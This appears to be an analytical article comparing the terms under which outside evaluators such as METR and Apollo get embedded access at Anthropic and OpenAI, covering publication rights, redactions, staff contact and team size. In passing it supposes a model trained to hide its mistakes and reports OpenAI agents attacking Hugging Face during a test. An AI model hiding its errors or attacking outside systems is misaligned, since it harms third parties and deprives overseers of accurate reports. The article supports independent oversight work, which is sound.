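In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The terms the two companies have agreed are better evidence than the promises or the leaks.

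| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | Systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
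| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved |
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports by Apollo |
| What the developer can remove | Sensitive information | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence |
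| Whether evaluators can reveal a removal | Not independently | Yes, and they can dispute it in public | Yes, and they can explain its effect |

The summer pilot gave the public the least information. METR and Redwood agreed to its terms and said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. The pilot was still useful, since OpenAI received the full report and says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators hadn't verified those fixes when they published, so readers have only OpenAI's word for them. A right to retest would be a sensible addition to any such agreement.

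METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three on publication, but accounts differ on whether some material is withheld from METR or only redacted from its reports. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead says Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators who have read a document can tell the public that its removal weakens a conclusion, but they may not know a document exists if they never saw it.

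Even narrow categories can cover a lot, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November study showed. A study of how fast a company develops models naturally contains many commercially sensitive details.

Apollo writes that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". So OpenAI has no general right to suppress an unfavorable finding by Apollo. But if the finding rests on confidential evidence, the public may get the conclusion without the support, and a sceptical reader could then dismiss it. The word "request" also leaves open what happens if Apollo refuses.

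These are Apollo's terms, and the other three organisations working with OpenAI have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it probably won't give the public an audit.

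Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Whether Anthropic can veto a report therefore depends on which evaluator wrote it.

### What readers can infer from a missing finding

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's training process rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, but the published report doesn't mention it. Readers can't know what the evaluator found, and how they should interpret the lack of any mention depends on the terms of the evaluator's access and right to publish.

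Under the terms of the summer pilot, readers can conclude very little when a summary doesn't mention an issue. The evaluators might have looked for it and found nothing, lacked the access to look, left it out to keep the summary short, or had it redacted without being able to reveal the redaction independently.

METR could report that Anthropic had removed a passage about training and that METR considered the removal unjustified. If METR's report mentions neither a problem nor a removal, Anthropic is much less likely to have redacted a finding. METR may still not have looked for a problem, or may have decided that the point wasn't worth a dispute, as it sometimes did in its spring report.

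Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers might then learn that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something about how it trained the model. OpenAI could have refused because the fact was damaging, because it was a trade secret or because the employee was wrong, so the refusal gives investigators something to investigate but is only weak evidence of concealment.

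An example with invented numbers shows how valuable the right to disclose removed findings and gaps in access is. In 300 of 1,000 evaluations, the model has a serious problem. Evaluators get enough access to check 700 of the models and find all 210 problems among them. The other 300 models go unchecked, including 90 with a serious problem. Developers then remove 70 of the 210 findings.

| | Evaluators can't reveal removals or gaps in access | Evaluators reveal nine in ten of them |
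|---|---|---|
| Checked, no problem | 490 | 490 |
| Problem found, then removed without a word | 70 | 7 |
| Never checked, and the report doesn't say so | 300 | 30 |
| All silent reports | 860 | 527 |
| Silent reports where the model has the problem | 160 (19%) | 16 (3%) |

A reader should put the chance of a problem at 30% before reading the report. A report that mentions no problem lowers that estimate to 19% in one case and 3% in the other, although the evaluators did identical work. Most of the hidden problems in the first column come from models that nobody checked, so a duty to disclose gaps in access can matter more than a duty to disclose redactions.

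The calculation assumes that evaluators nearly always use their right to mention removals. But an evaluator can keep quiet to preserve a good relationship, and readers can't tell whether it did. A standard statement about redactions in every report would reduce this problem, because readers would notice if it were missing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face attack, opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to the conclusions. Such a statement would still rest on the evaluator's judgment of what was important.

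### Why insiders matter for evidence of intent

Outsiders can often tell from a log that someone changed a test, but only people inside the company are likely to know what was said in the meeting where they changed it. At Volkswagen, an employee told regulators what the software did.

OpenAI's November terms provide weak access to employees and internal records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That probably won't bother an employee who has noticed a faulty grader, but one who believes a manager rigged a test may well say nothing, so the terms are better suited to finding mistakes than manipulation.

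OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and can use a process to get statements about things they learn informally. Both are real concessions, but both require evaluators to go through the company.

Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A worried employee can then talk to an evaluator without attracting attention. METR has also proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff. The exclusion of legally privileged material could still matter in a case of manipulation, because a company might, for instance, try to withhold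 a conversation like the one between Volkswagen's lawyer and its engineers about their files.

Employees who speak up may also lose their jobs. Devin Kim claims that xAI fired him for raising concerns. Companies sometimes dismiss safety researchers for good reasons, such as leaking a trade secret, and a researcher who is fired unfairly can still be wrong about the model. An investigator would want to know whether the company recorded its reason before the employee raised the concern, and how it had treated others who did the same thing. The fact that a dismissal followed a warning doesn't, by itself, establish the company's motive or whether anyone manipulated a test.

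### Secrets worth protecting

Developers have good reasons to keep some things from the public. A full account of a flaw in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, and details of how a company trains its models could save a rival months of work. If companies had to publish everything, they would probably let evaluators see less.

Developers also have to worry about evaluators' security, because an organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys earlier in 2026, and that its public-facing infrastructure was later systematically probed. The key was for public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

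Evaluators need privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully if the evaluators lack adequate protection from the developer. A company that can watch testers work learns which questions they ask. In the summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and supplied their devices. According to one of Reuters' sources, the companies have also discussed having employees observe embedded teams. That would help prevent leaks, but it would also show the company exactly what the evaluators were examining and make it harder for staff to talk freely.

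Some compromises protect secrets without losing much evidence. A report can mark each removal with its length and category, such as "two paragraphs on a security flaw", as Sato did informally for the GPT-5 report. Evaluators can delay publishing a flaw until the developer has fixed it. The evaluators and developer could also leave a sealed copy of the full report and its records with someone neither of them controls. Without that copy, a later investigator may have to rely on a suspected developer for the evidence if the evaluators' notes are all on devices that never leave its building.

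### The limits of embedding

Embedded evaluators can see things that outside testers can't. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo isn't neutral, since it is one of the organisations that would supply embedded evaluators. But the timing supports its argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

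The teams are small, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. They would have to keep up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and some of the material would go unread. A team that reads only some of the records can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If one record in 10,000 shows misbehaviour, a team that reads 5,000 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none. Software can search far more records, but Anthropic's first automated search for hacking incidents missed some. A clean report from a small team is therefore better evidence about what the team examined closely than about the whole company.

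Embedded teams also depend on goodwill. An engineer can take a week to answer a question, and evaluators can rarely tell whether the engineer is busy or stalling. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to let it in.

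The companies also decide who gets deeper access. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio's current review. Starting with a trial period is reasonable, but it means that an evaluator's first report on a developer can affect whether the developer offers it better terms. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its work for this reason. METR and Redwood have acknowledged a similar pressure. They said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced their judgment calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report.

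Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months are likely to start seeing its problems from the inside, which helps them understand what they find but also makes it easier to excuse. Commercial ties, such as Accenture's other business with Anthropic, can add to this. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. It would help to change some of the team each year and to have a colleague who has never worked at the company review the draft.

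The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would keep secrets from passing between rivals, but it could make the problem of familiarity worse. Evaluators would see only one company's practices at a time, and if that company did something unusually careless, they might come to think of it as normal.
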